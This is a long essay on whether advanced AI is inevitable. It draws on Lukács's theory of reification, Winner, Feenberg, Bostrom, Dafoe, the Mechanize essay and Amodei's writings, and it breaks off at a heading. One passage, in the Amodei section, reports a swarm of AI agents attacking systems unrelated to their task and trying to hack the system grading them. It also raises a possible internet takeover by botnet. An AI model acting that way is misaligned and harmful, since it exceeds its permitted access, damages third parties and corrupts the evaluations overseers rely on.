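Lukács did not think that people could escape second nature by noticing that they had made it. In the last part of the essay, *The Standpoint of the Proletariat*, he wrote that exposing the rigidity of society as a fiction, however thoroughly, could not abolish its reality in practice. A tenant who knows that people created rent still has to pay it. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek later made a similar point about money, arguing that people treat it as if it were valuable in itself even when they know better. In a phrase quoted in an MR Online essay on Lukács and labour, he called them "fetishists in practice, not in theory".

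For Lukács, an individual faces the world as a set of finished facts and can only accept or reject them inwardly. He had little respect for that kind of freedom, because it takes for granted that the world will stay as it is. Lukács thought that only a class acting together could change the facts, and that it could not do so in "a single act". He expected a long series of struggles, in which new arrangements would also become fixed.

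Lukács's best example of a law giving way is the length of the working day. An employer who has bought a day's labour claims the right to as many hours as possible. The worker, who has to be fit to sell another day's labour tomorrow, claims the right to a limit. The rules of exchange support both claims, so they cannot settle the dispute. Lukács quoted Marx's conclusion that "between equal rights force decides." In Britain, Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day in 1847, after a long campaign. A mill owner who had shortened the day alone would have risked losing business to the others, but the Act bound all of them. The case supports Lukács's view that collective action is needed, but it gives less support to his belief in revolution, since an existing parliament passed the law and the mills stayed in private hands.

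Karpf's remark that nothing about the AI future is inevitable is a fair reply to the strong inevitability claim, but if Lukács is right, it is incomplete. An engineer who hears it and resigns will probably be replaced within weeks, and may conclude that the remark was wrong. It is true of what people could do together, but the engineer took it to be about what one person could do. To be useful, a claim that AI is a choice has to specify who could make that choice and what would let them make it together, such as a union, a law or a treaty.

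Lukács also helps explain why people slide from the conditional claim to the strong one. Both claims fit everything a single engineer or company experiences, and people who only observe the whole system as spectators can easily miss the difference.

Lukács criticized the social democrats of his time for accepting the course of the economy as fixed and adding an ethical ideal on top. Someone could treat AI the same way, by taking its development as settled and writing principles for its responsible use. Those principles might still do some good, but if they assume a fixed timetable for more capable models, they leave the timetable for others to decide.

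### Reification in writing about AI

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay about the claim that AI is inevitable, appeared on the Substack page jodi7768. Its author is almost certainly Jodi Dean, since InfluenceWatch's *Jodi Dean* lists the same handle for Dean on X. Dean is a political theorist, according to the European Graduate School's *Jodi Dean*, and teaches at Hobart and William Smith Colleges in New York State.

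Dean, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that calling AI inevitable helps to make it happen. Technology companies need enormous sums for data, computing and energy, and investors are more willing to fund something they think is certain to happen. This fits the computing example well, although Dean does not trace any particular investment to claims of inevitability. Dean also separates three ideas that the word "inevitable" combines: that people cannot stop AI, that they should not stop it, and that they should build and spread it as fast as possible. Nobody can prevent death altogether, for example, but hardly anyone concludes that it should come sooner.

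Dean's fetish differs from Marx's because it depends on people with money and power repeating the claim, which Dean finally calls "a statement of the strong". Rent would still be due if every landlord kept quiet about it, and competition would still press AI companies to spend if their executives stopped talking about the future. Lukács would have added that the executives are under pressure themselves. The employees' statement on pacing supports him, since its signers complained of pressure from competitors. But some people who describe that pressure also profit from giving in to it, so Dean has reason to be suspicious.

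In *The reified mind*, the critic Rob Horning describes what language models produce as language in "commodified form". Users can get finished sentences for some practical purpose without anyone having had to say them. Horning worries that people who get used to this may stop using language to work out new thoughts.

The comparison with Marx is most convincing when applied to the people whose work a model's answer hides. The answer depends on the millions of people whose writing went into the training data and on workers who rated earlier answers, but it seems to come from the machine, as the rent seemed to come from the field. Horning's claim that models produce no new meanings is less convincing, because a sentence that nobody has written before can tell its reader something new, however the machine arrived at it. Horning also says that capital is "always compelled" to use technology for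 ultimately the same purposes, whatever the technology can do. That makes capital sound like a natural force, which is the habit of thought that Lukács wanted to explain.

Peter Hudis's *Digital Reification and the Future of Critical Thought* (July 2026) is about thinking more generally. Hudis credits Lukács with extending reification from the labour process to thought and culture, and asks what this can contribute to debates about human cognition now that machines increasingly manipulate thought. Horning and Hudis both ask what AI does to the people who use it, rather than whether its development is inevitable. The two questions would be connected if people who relied on ready-made language became less able to imagine alternatives, but at present this is conjecture.

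### Lukács and Winner on the source of the problem

Lukács and Winner describe many of the same experiences. Winner's reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to the available means, would not have surprised Lukács. But they disagree about the cause. Winner thinks large technical systems have requirements that whoever runs them must meet, and that it makes fairly little difference who owns them. Lukács traces the problem to the commodity form, and thinks technology seems independent mainly because capitalism has organized it.

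Lukács argued from the example of ancient states, which used standardized mass labour to dig canals in Egypt and work the Roman mines. In his view these projects did not produce a second nature, because the societies around them still organized production in other ways. If he is right, large-scale technique is not enough by itself to produce one. The evidence is thin, however, since few of the people who dug the canals recorded how their society looked to them.

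Winner's best counterexample is the socialist state, which abolished private ownership of industry and then ran its factories in much the usual way. A follower of Lukács could answer that Lukács expected this. He wrote that taking power, and even organizing the economy on socialist lines, were "only stages" in overcoming reification. But if reification can outlast the private ownership of industry, defenders of the theory have to say what would count as evidence against it. Winner made a similar complaint about Ellul.

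Some of the cases in Winner's book favour one explanation and some the other. Moltke's mobilization timetable was not a commodity, and its rigidity had more to do with railways and secrecy than with any market. Lukács cited the army's independence from civilian government as an example of a specialized part that develops by its own momentum, but he attributed this to the capitalist division of labour, which seems an indirect explanation. The Skolt herders are a mixed case, because the snowmobile itself made the reindeer wild, but the market helped turn some herders into wage labourers.

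Lukács's account implies that a publicly owned AI developer with no rivals and nothing to sell would face little pressure to train ever larger models. Winner's implies that the organization would still look for reasons to continue, as NASA did after the moon landings. Lukács's account seems to fit the current race better, because competition for customers and capital explains a good deal of the present spending. Winner's better explains what happens once hospitals and tax offices can no longer easily do without AI models. Neither explains much about rivalry between states, which can drive a weapons programme without any market.

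Winner and Lukács also disagree about the remedy. Winner wanted citizens to help design technologies, and suggested that groups give one up for a while to learn how it had changed them. Lukács would probably have objected that the group would gain insight but no power, since it would return to the same economy. He wanted the working class to take control of production. Winner's proposals are easier to try, but less suited to a problem in which anyone who stops alone falls behind.

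### Objections to Lukács

In the 1967 preface, Lukács wrote that he had made a "fundamental and crude error" in the book by treating alienation and objectification as the same thing. Objectification means putting human thought or effort into an outward form, as people do whenever they speak or make a tool. No society could do without it. Alienation occurs only when the things people have made come to cripple or dominate them. Someone who confuses the two will think that freedom requires getting rid of everything outside the human mind.

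The correction applies to AI. A trained model is an objectification of human work, but so is a dictionary, and that alone is no reason to object to either. The critic has to show that the model, or the way companies use it, dominates somebody. The central argument about second nature survives the correction because it concerns social relations that look like natural facts, not manufactured objects in themselves.

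Some admirers think he conceded too much. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Marx and Lukács*, calls it one of the great ironies of intellectual history that both men failed to appreciate their own early works. The party had condemned the book when it appeared. Lukács still defended it in *Tailism and the Dialectic* (1926), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he publicly retracted his views in the 1930s, when he lived in Moscow and was at least outwardly submissive to Stalinism. Fear cannot fully explain his 1967 criticism of the book, however, because by then he was openly criticizing Stalin, and he gave reasons that readers can check.

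The German philosopher Theodor Adorno accused Lukács of idealism, roughly the view that mind or activity produces reality. Lukács had called the working class the "identical subject-object" of history, meaning that it makes the social world and can come to recognize that world as its own product. Adorno and other critics took this to promise a society in which people could understand everything as the product of their own will. Any real society would still have to deal with scarce metals, the limits of chips and the unintended effects of its own decisions.

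Defenders reply that Lukács described the struggle against reification as never ending, and some passages support them. He wrote of an unbroken alternation between hardening and movement, and said that many objects, above all nature, would remain more or less untouched. Other passages fit Adorno's reading better. In 1967 Lukács himself largely sided with the critics, calling the identical subject-object an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel", who had described history as mind coming to know itself. It is safer to keep the account of second nature and drop the promise that people could abolish it completely.

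The proletariat is harder to drop from Lukács's argument, because he needed someone who could act. He chose the working class because of how workers experience society, not simply because he believed they were wise. He thought workers and owners both meet society as a set of alien facts, but owners can at least see themselves as active. Workers have to sell their activity by the hour, so they experience themselves as both people and goods. This contradiction pushes them to ask how the system works, though he did not say they would automatically find the answer.

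By 1923, workers in Germany and Hungary had already refused to rise in support of revolutionary regimes. Westerman's *The Reification of Consciousness* describes the book Lukács published that year as an attempt to understand why. His answer was to distinguish what workers actually thought from the consciousness he could "impute" to them, meaning the understanding that fitted their position. In 1967 Lukács admitted that it would have been a miracle if this imputed consciousness had turned into revolutionary practice.

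Feminist philosophers later developed a part of the idea that doesn't depend on revolution, that a person's social position can make some facts about society easier to learn. Employees of AI companies help produce the competition they complain about, and many of them know it. But they are well paid, some own shares in their companies, and those who signed the statement on pacing asked a government to act. If no group has the role that Lukács gave to the proletariat, collective action is still possible, but his theory gives no reason to expect it.

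Feenberg has tried to rebuild the theory for technology without relying on a single class. He argues that designers build the priorities of the people who commission a device into it, and that once the device is in use those priorities look like technical necessity. Second nature is then partly designed, and the people who live with a design can sometimes change it. One of his examples is Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone service introduced in the early 1980s to give people access to information. Users turned it into a means of conversation by sending each other messages. In another example, AIDS patients in the United States pressed for access to experimental treatments and changed how doctors ran clinical trials.

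These cases show people altering a technical system without waiting for a revolution, which is more than Lukács could offer. They are less helpful to someone who wants to prevent a technology from being built, since Minitel's users changed the network's purpose only after France had installed it.

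## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever people choose

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom.

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependencies the tech tree, and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

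Part of the essay's evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method still used to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The essay quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". Its example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, when enough computing power to train such a model had, by the essay's estimate, been available only since around 2020.

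Barnett and colleagues also point to similarities between societies that had no contact with each other, and infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency and officials who collected taxes.

The argument so far leaves open the possibility that people could decline to build something, so it also needs a claim about competition. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which coal and gas can replace. They think refusal fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Advanced AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that did without it would soon fall far behind.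 If two economies start out the same size, and the one with AI grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first will be about four and a half times as large after twenty years.

### What simultaneous inventions show

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had never filed for a patent, Americans would very probably have had telephones soon anyway. But the cases do not show what would have happened if everyone had refused to develop the technology, and neither does Heisenberg's argument about Hahn and uranium fission.

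Bell and Gray also had a lot in common. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. They drew on the same science and hoped for patents from the same office. It is not very surprising that two people with the same goal and the same materials made the same invention, but their case is weaker evidence about what a society with different goals would invent.

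The jet engine also depended on funding. Whittle patented a design in 1930, but the British Air Ministry showed little interest and in 1935 declined to pay the £5 renewal fee, so the patent lapsed. Private investors then backed Whittle, while the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel backed von Ohain. If Europe had been less interested in fast aircraft, both engines might have come years later, even though the necessary science existed.

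For AI, this point supports both sides. Many of the early prerequisites were by-products. Chip makers developed graphics processors largely for video games, and people filled the internet with text for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody could have withheld these from AI without knowing what they would lead to, which favours the determinists. But developers now buy most of the extra computing power specifically for AI, and a data centre that costs billions of dollars is much easier to notice and refuse than a by-product.

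Drago adds in *Technocalvinism* that particular choices made AI arrive sooner. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind most language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began with donors who did not expect a return. These examples are convincing evidence that choices affect when AI is developed, but Barnett and colleagues could accept them all and reply that someone else would have developed it later.

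Another problem is that lists of simultaneous inventions include only things that somebody invented. They leave out any device that many people could have built but nobody did, so Merton's figures, however large, cannot show how often people leave a possible technology alone.

### The wheel, and how broadly to describe an invention

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently. Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, replies that the Aztecs knew of the wheel and put it on toys but did not use it for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago thinks people could have pushed handcarts, and points out that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

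The history of handcarts is fairly strong evidence that a useful device can take a very long time to come into common use, even after people have everything they need to make it. Europe had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. Hero's cart, which was used only in the theatre, is another example.

A determinist could answer that Mexico is full of cars today. Drago calls this kind of answer unfalsifiable, because with unlimited time any gap can count as a delay. Mexicans also got the wheeled vehicle from people who already had it, so its presence there is evidence of spread rather than independent invention. Drago makes a similar complaint about the phrase "overwhelming advantages". If people judge which technologies had such advantages by which ones got built, no refusal could count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues can avoid this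 problem by naming the advantage beforehand. They partly do so for AI by predicting rapid economic growth, but they give no date.

Convergence also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. Two societies are more likely to share writing, which covers both clay tablets in Mesopotamia and bark paper in Mesoamerica, than to share a particular script. The Mechanize essay opens with a narrow choice between AI agents that replace workers and AI tools that assist them. Both are advanced AI, so the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish don't help predict which kind will prevail.

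Barnett and colleagues therefore need a separate argument about cost. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Drago thinks tools that assist people might keep up with robots that replace them, because the tools would have more customers and so might improve faster. Very capable narrow systems could also do much of what people want from general ones, and Drago suggests more programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

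Drago admits there is no guarantee that this would work, and Workshop Labs is trying to build the kind of AI Drago recommends. The argument also relied partly on how poor AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. Barnett and colleagues seem right about jobs where the customer only wants a clean room. Their argument is weaker for jobs where customers prefer a person or the law requires one.

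### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom's claim differs from the Mechanize argument in several ways. It concerns capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, whichever machines provide them. It sets no date, and Bostrom accepts that funding can change which capabilities come first. It also does not imply that people will use a capability once they have it. He allows that if history ran again, inventions might arrive slowly, with no industrial revolution.

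Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent, successful refusal to build AGI would be an example of the second.

He does give a reason to doubt that such a refusal would last: progress in other fields makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. Suppose again that chips provide a third more computing per dollar each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in 24 years, and better training methods would reduce that further. A government could monitor the handful of companies that can spend $1 billion, but far more people can spend $1 million. A ban on training AGI would probably have to slow chip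 progress too, or become much stricter over time, in order to last.

Critics of determinism often cite moments when a great deal depended on one person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. Bostrom's partial answer is that history could be unpredictable in detail but predictable in the long run, just as it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. However, the traveller arrives because she wants to get there, and humanity has not agreed on a destination. A nuclear war might also have ended most research, in which case the conjecture would not have applied.

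### Dafoe's selection mechanism

Bostrom's conjecture does not explain why every society would fail to hold back. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies can choose what to adopt, but those that adopt what works become richer and stronger. The rest must then copy these societies or risk losing their resources to them.

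A common argument against determinism is that technology opens a door but does not make anyone go through it. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then a director at Google DeepMind, agreed that technology only opens the door, but said "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

The mechanism can spread a technology that makes most people worse off. Dafoe mentioned evidence that the typical person's health and welfare declined after the agricultural revolution. Suppose a valley could feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The farmers might be shorter and sicker, but if the two groups fought over the valley, the farmers would probably win. Farming could spread this way even if everyone preferred to live as a forager.

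For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

- The technology gives the people who adopt it a real advantage in wealth or force.
- Falling behind is costly. A firm can go bankrupt and a state can lose a war, but a fairly rich country can stay poorer than its neighbour for generations and keep its independence.
- The people who refuse it cannot get the same advantage some other way, or shelter behind an ally who has it.
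- The competition lasts long enough for the advantage to tell.
- No government or agreement restrains all the competitors at once.

The argument also works better for broad trends than for details. Competition made armies likely to adopt engines, but it did not determine who would design them or what every vehicle would look like. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the social constructivists had good tools for explaining particular designs but poor ones for explaining trends over centuries.

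AI that could do most cognitive work would probably meet most of these conditions. The United States and China are rivals, such AI would be useful to both armies and firms, and no agreement currently restrains everyone. The second condition is the most doubtful, because trailing in economic growth is much less dangerous than losing a war, but it would also be met if the growth brought military advantage.

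A more serious difficulty is that Dafoe's account begins when somebody is already using the technology. It explains well why others would then follow, but nobody has yet won or lost anything by having AGI. Developers are racing to build it because they expect it to bring an advantage. They may be right, but unlike a defeat in war, an expectation can change with new evidence or a credible promise from a rival.

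### How many would have to refuse

Dafoe's mechanism supports the conditional claim, because the pressure starts only when some group adopts the technology. The strong claim also requires that some group will always adopt it. The best argument for this is that preventing AGI would require everyone who could build it to refuse.

Suppose three developers could build AGI, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back for ten years. The chance that all three hold back is about 73%. With twenty such developers, it falls to about 12%. If the cost of training drops as in the earlier example, more developers will be able to build AGI, and the strong claim will become more plausible each year.

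This reasoning assumes that the developers decide separately. If each could check that the others had stopped, one developer's restraint would make the others' more likely. A law could also bind all the developers in a country at once. Determinists tend to treat people's ability to act together as fixed, although it has grown a lot. No government in 1500 could have run a worldwide vaccination campaign, but by 1980 governments had worked together to eradicate smallpox. The determinists' best answer is that institutions strong enough to control AI might take a century to build, while AGI may take much less time.

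The same example shows why the argument is stronger over long periods. A 10% chance per decade that a developer gives in becomes about a 41% chance over five decades, if nothing else changes. Someone could therefore doubt that AGI will arrive against people's wishes in the next twenty years and still think it would be very hard to prevent for two hundred years.

### Whether to hasten it

Barnett and colleagues want people to help bring about full automation, and the claim that it will happen anyway doesn't by itself give people a reason to help. They write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start. That leaves out slowing it down, which they accept elsewhere is possible. If full automation is coming anyway, an engineer who joins Mechanize changes only when it comes and perhaps what form it takes, so the decision to join depends on whether it would be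 better for automation to come sooner.

Barnett and his co-authors argue that hastening advanced AI would be good, mainly because it would bring medical cures and material abundance. These benefits would be very large. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI soon prevented a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save about 6 million people. But if losing a year of preparation raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be about 8 million people. Barnett has argued elsewhere that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance that AIs seize power by force, and if he is right, hastening looks much better. The essay does not compare the benefits of hastening with the added risk.

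Barnett has also published forecasts that make the benefits less certain. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. People could still live without wages, as many pensioners do, and Mechanize expects them to live on government support, investments or charity. Drago answers that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to insist on such support. Barnett had acknowledged part of this problem in his article, writing that AGI might be bad for people if they lost their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

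The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this is revealing, because AI companies are short of talented people and can recruit them more easily if those people believe the outcome is settled. Drago also compares the founders to Marx, who called for a revolution while claiming that it was historically inevitable, and argues that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it.

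The conclusion of that last argument does not follow, because people can be certain something will happen and still pay to make it happen sooner. A family that is certain to move house next month may pay for help to move next week. A commercial motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. The job advertisement does show that Mechanize expects more engineers to affect the timing. If they do, engineers who stay away must also affect it to some degree.

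A person can accept much of the determinism and still reject the conclusion. For example, *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that how people produce things largely shapes their society. Rice farmers have to share irrigation and agree on when to drain their fields, while wheat suits separate family farms. For the same reason, the writer worries about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work.

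The best example in *Water Above the Ocean* is the end of British rule. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually, because Britain could not afford to run such an empire for ever. But Canada and Australia took power slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. If AI resembles this, the way it arrives could matter enormously even if its arrival is inevitable. The writer does not want to stop American AI progress, and expects people to die because of delays to self-driving cars. But *Water Above the Ocean* argues that people who speed up AI should admit that they are leaving society less time to prepare, and not pose as "innocent agents of gravity".

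Effective accelerationism (e/acc) welcomes the outcome more openly. The movement began on Twitter in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders borrowed an idea from physics, that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They saw life, markets and AI as stages of one process, and thought people should help it along. But even if this tendency exists, that is no reason to support it. Forest fires also use up energy quickly, and people put them out. Barnett and colleagues make a better argument, because they at least defend automation by what it would do for people.

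### Different readings of history

Most of these arguments rely on the past, and people disagree about what it shows. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied a closely related dispute over whether AGI will transform society. They call those who expect this "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this change is certain, while weak ones, including Bostrom, think it is only likely.

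The idea that competition makes advanced AI inevitable is older than Mechanize. Fisher and Severini trace it to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge had argued ten years earlier that machines would surpass people. The 1993 paper added that the advantages of such machines were so great that people would do anything to build them first.

According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps differ on three questions that science cannot settle: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. The first question matters less to the Mechanize argument, because an employer can replace a worker with a machine that does the job, whether or not the machine counts as intelligent.

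The last question is hard because the same past data can fit different forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially, while the forecaster Theodore Modis thinks such growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. One that starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, reaches 31 after five years and only about 500 after ten. Someone with only the first five years of data would have great difficulty telling the two curves apart.

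Both sides face objections that are hard to answer. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use that levelled off at about 72% of people, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini challenge Kurzweil by citing economists who found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so the number of researchers must double in that time to keep up the same pace. Advanced AI could supply those researchers, but that assumes AI will be good at research.

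Fisher and Severini go too far when they suggest that confidence in AGI has more to do with faith than with science. A forecast for 2045 needs a theory of how technology develops over decades, but one for next year can rely mostly on what models do now. As AI becomes more capable, interpretations of history become less relevant to whether AGI is possible and more relevant to whether people could refuse to build it.

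They are more convincing about the effects of belief. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. This helps fill the gap in Dafoe's account, because until AGI exists, its advantages can influence people only through their expectations. The belief could still be true. If AGI is feasible, companies that believe in it will probably discover this sooner because they will spend more on trying to build it.

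## The argument for building AI because others will

People who feared AGI founded several of the companies now trying to build it. They reasoned that somebody would build it whether or not they took part, and that it would be better if careful people did.

Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other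 company and country paused too, and he said he thought so.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said they had come to expect AI to matter enormously for the economy and national security, and so "we really needed to get it right".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, states the argument plainly. It acknowledges that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position" because the company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but develops it anyway. It calls this a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it argues, it is better "to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

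The bet depends only on the conditional claim of inevitability, although the word "regardless" suggests the strong one. It requires that AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, but AI's arrival could still depend on what everyone does together. Askell and colleagues seem to accept this, because they also wrote that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

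Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued mainly from the needs of research. Anthropic thought it "necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems" because the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. A company that stayed well behind could study neither. The argument still assumes that somebody will build such models, since otherwise nobody would need to make them safe. Anthropic said it might prefer AI progress to take centuries, but that people should plan for what they expect to happen rather than what they wish for. That is sensible advice for events the planner cannot influence, such as earthquakes, but Anthropic was helping to bring about what it was preparing for.

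### When joining lowers the risk

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the premise. A group of careful founders is deciding whether to start an AI company. If they stay out, there is a 0.7 probability that others will build powerful AI, and a 0.20 probability that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.14.

If the founders join, their money and talent make it certain that somebody builds powerful AI, but their influence cuts the risk from that AI to 0.15. Because the AI is certain to be built, the total risk is also 0.15, which is slightly higher than if the founders had stayed out.

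If others were certain to build it anyway, staying out would leave a risk of 0.20, and joining would lower it to 0.15. That removes a quarter of the risk, even though the founders are exactly as careful as before. With these figures, joining lowers the risk only if the probability that others would build it anyway is above 0.75.

That threshold assumes that AI is certain to be built if the founders join. If their joining raised the probability only from 0.7 to 0.8, the total risk would be 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, and joining would be the safer choice. The founders' argument therefore requires only that their entry make little difference to whether AI gets built, not that AI be inevitable.

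The founders also need their entry to make little difference to when powerful AI arrives. Suppose again that others are certain to build it, but the founders' entry brings it forward by three years, and each lost year of preparation adds 0.02 to the risk. The risk if they join is then 0.15 + 0.06, or 0.21, compared with 0.20 if they don't, so joining does harm even though AI was coming regardless.

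### Amodei on stopping, steering and slowing

Amodei has written about the premise more often than any other head of an AI company, and his position has changed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, while the risks are "not predetermined". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He meant that people can choose what order to build things in, what to use them for and how to introduce them to society.

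Amodei already had a limited slowdown in mind. He wanted interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, to mature before the models became too powerful. If controls on chip exports gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could give up part of it to allow time for that work. If both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, Amodei thought, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

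In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He gave these reasons:

- The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
- A company that declined to build it would hardly delay it, because its rivals would soon get there.
- If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

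The last two are conditional claims, one about companies and the other about countries. The first is closer to the strong claim, and Amodei went further, writing that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor in 1947. Even if he is right, a process that has taken almost eighty years could presumably have taken seventy or a hundred, so his claim is a poor reason to think nobody can slow it.

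Amodei did see a way to "a slight moderation" in AI development. Democracies could hold back the autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use the time to build AI more carefully. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even this because there was so much money to be made.

By June, Amodei wanted much stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough, now that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that AI posed real risks to computer security. He proposed compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block the release of unsafe models, much as regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. These rules would set how safe a model had to be, but would not directly limit how fast models could improve.

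In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace." He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

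Amodei denied that he should have supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models then were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently on their own, so slowing down to study them would have taught researchers little about the risks of more capable models. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

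Both of Amodei's new reasons, and his point about bacteria, concern how much good a slowdown would do. His main objection in January had been that nobody could enforce one. A frightening incident might make other governments more willing to agree to a slowdown, but it does not by itself give anyone a way to inspect a Chinese data centre. Amodei did suggest a partial solution to the enforcement problem, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company, with much the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The last and vaguest part of the plan was coordination with authoritarian governments, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible".

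The change is also smaller than the quotations suggest. The lead he hoped to use in 2025 and the delay he asked for in September 2026 were each a year or two. In September, American companies, including his own, would have to slow down, whereas in January it was mainly the autocracies, with American companies using the lead to take a little more care.

In November, in the second part of that essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

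The main difference between a compulsory wait and a pause is that the wait ends on a known date, so it does not require China to stop as well. If American developers were a year ahead, they could wait 90 days four times before losing their lead, provided nothing else shortened it. Such a plan fits the conditional claim well because it slows AI only as much as one country can while its rivals continue, and it leaves open whether those rivals might agree to more.

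Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is consistent with the founding argument, even though others would presumably continue. With the invented numbers, a careful company that cannot lower the risk below 0.20 has no reason to take part, and might do harm by bringing the date forward.

### The promise to pause

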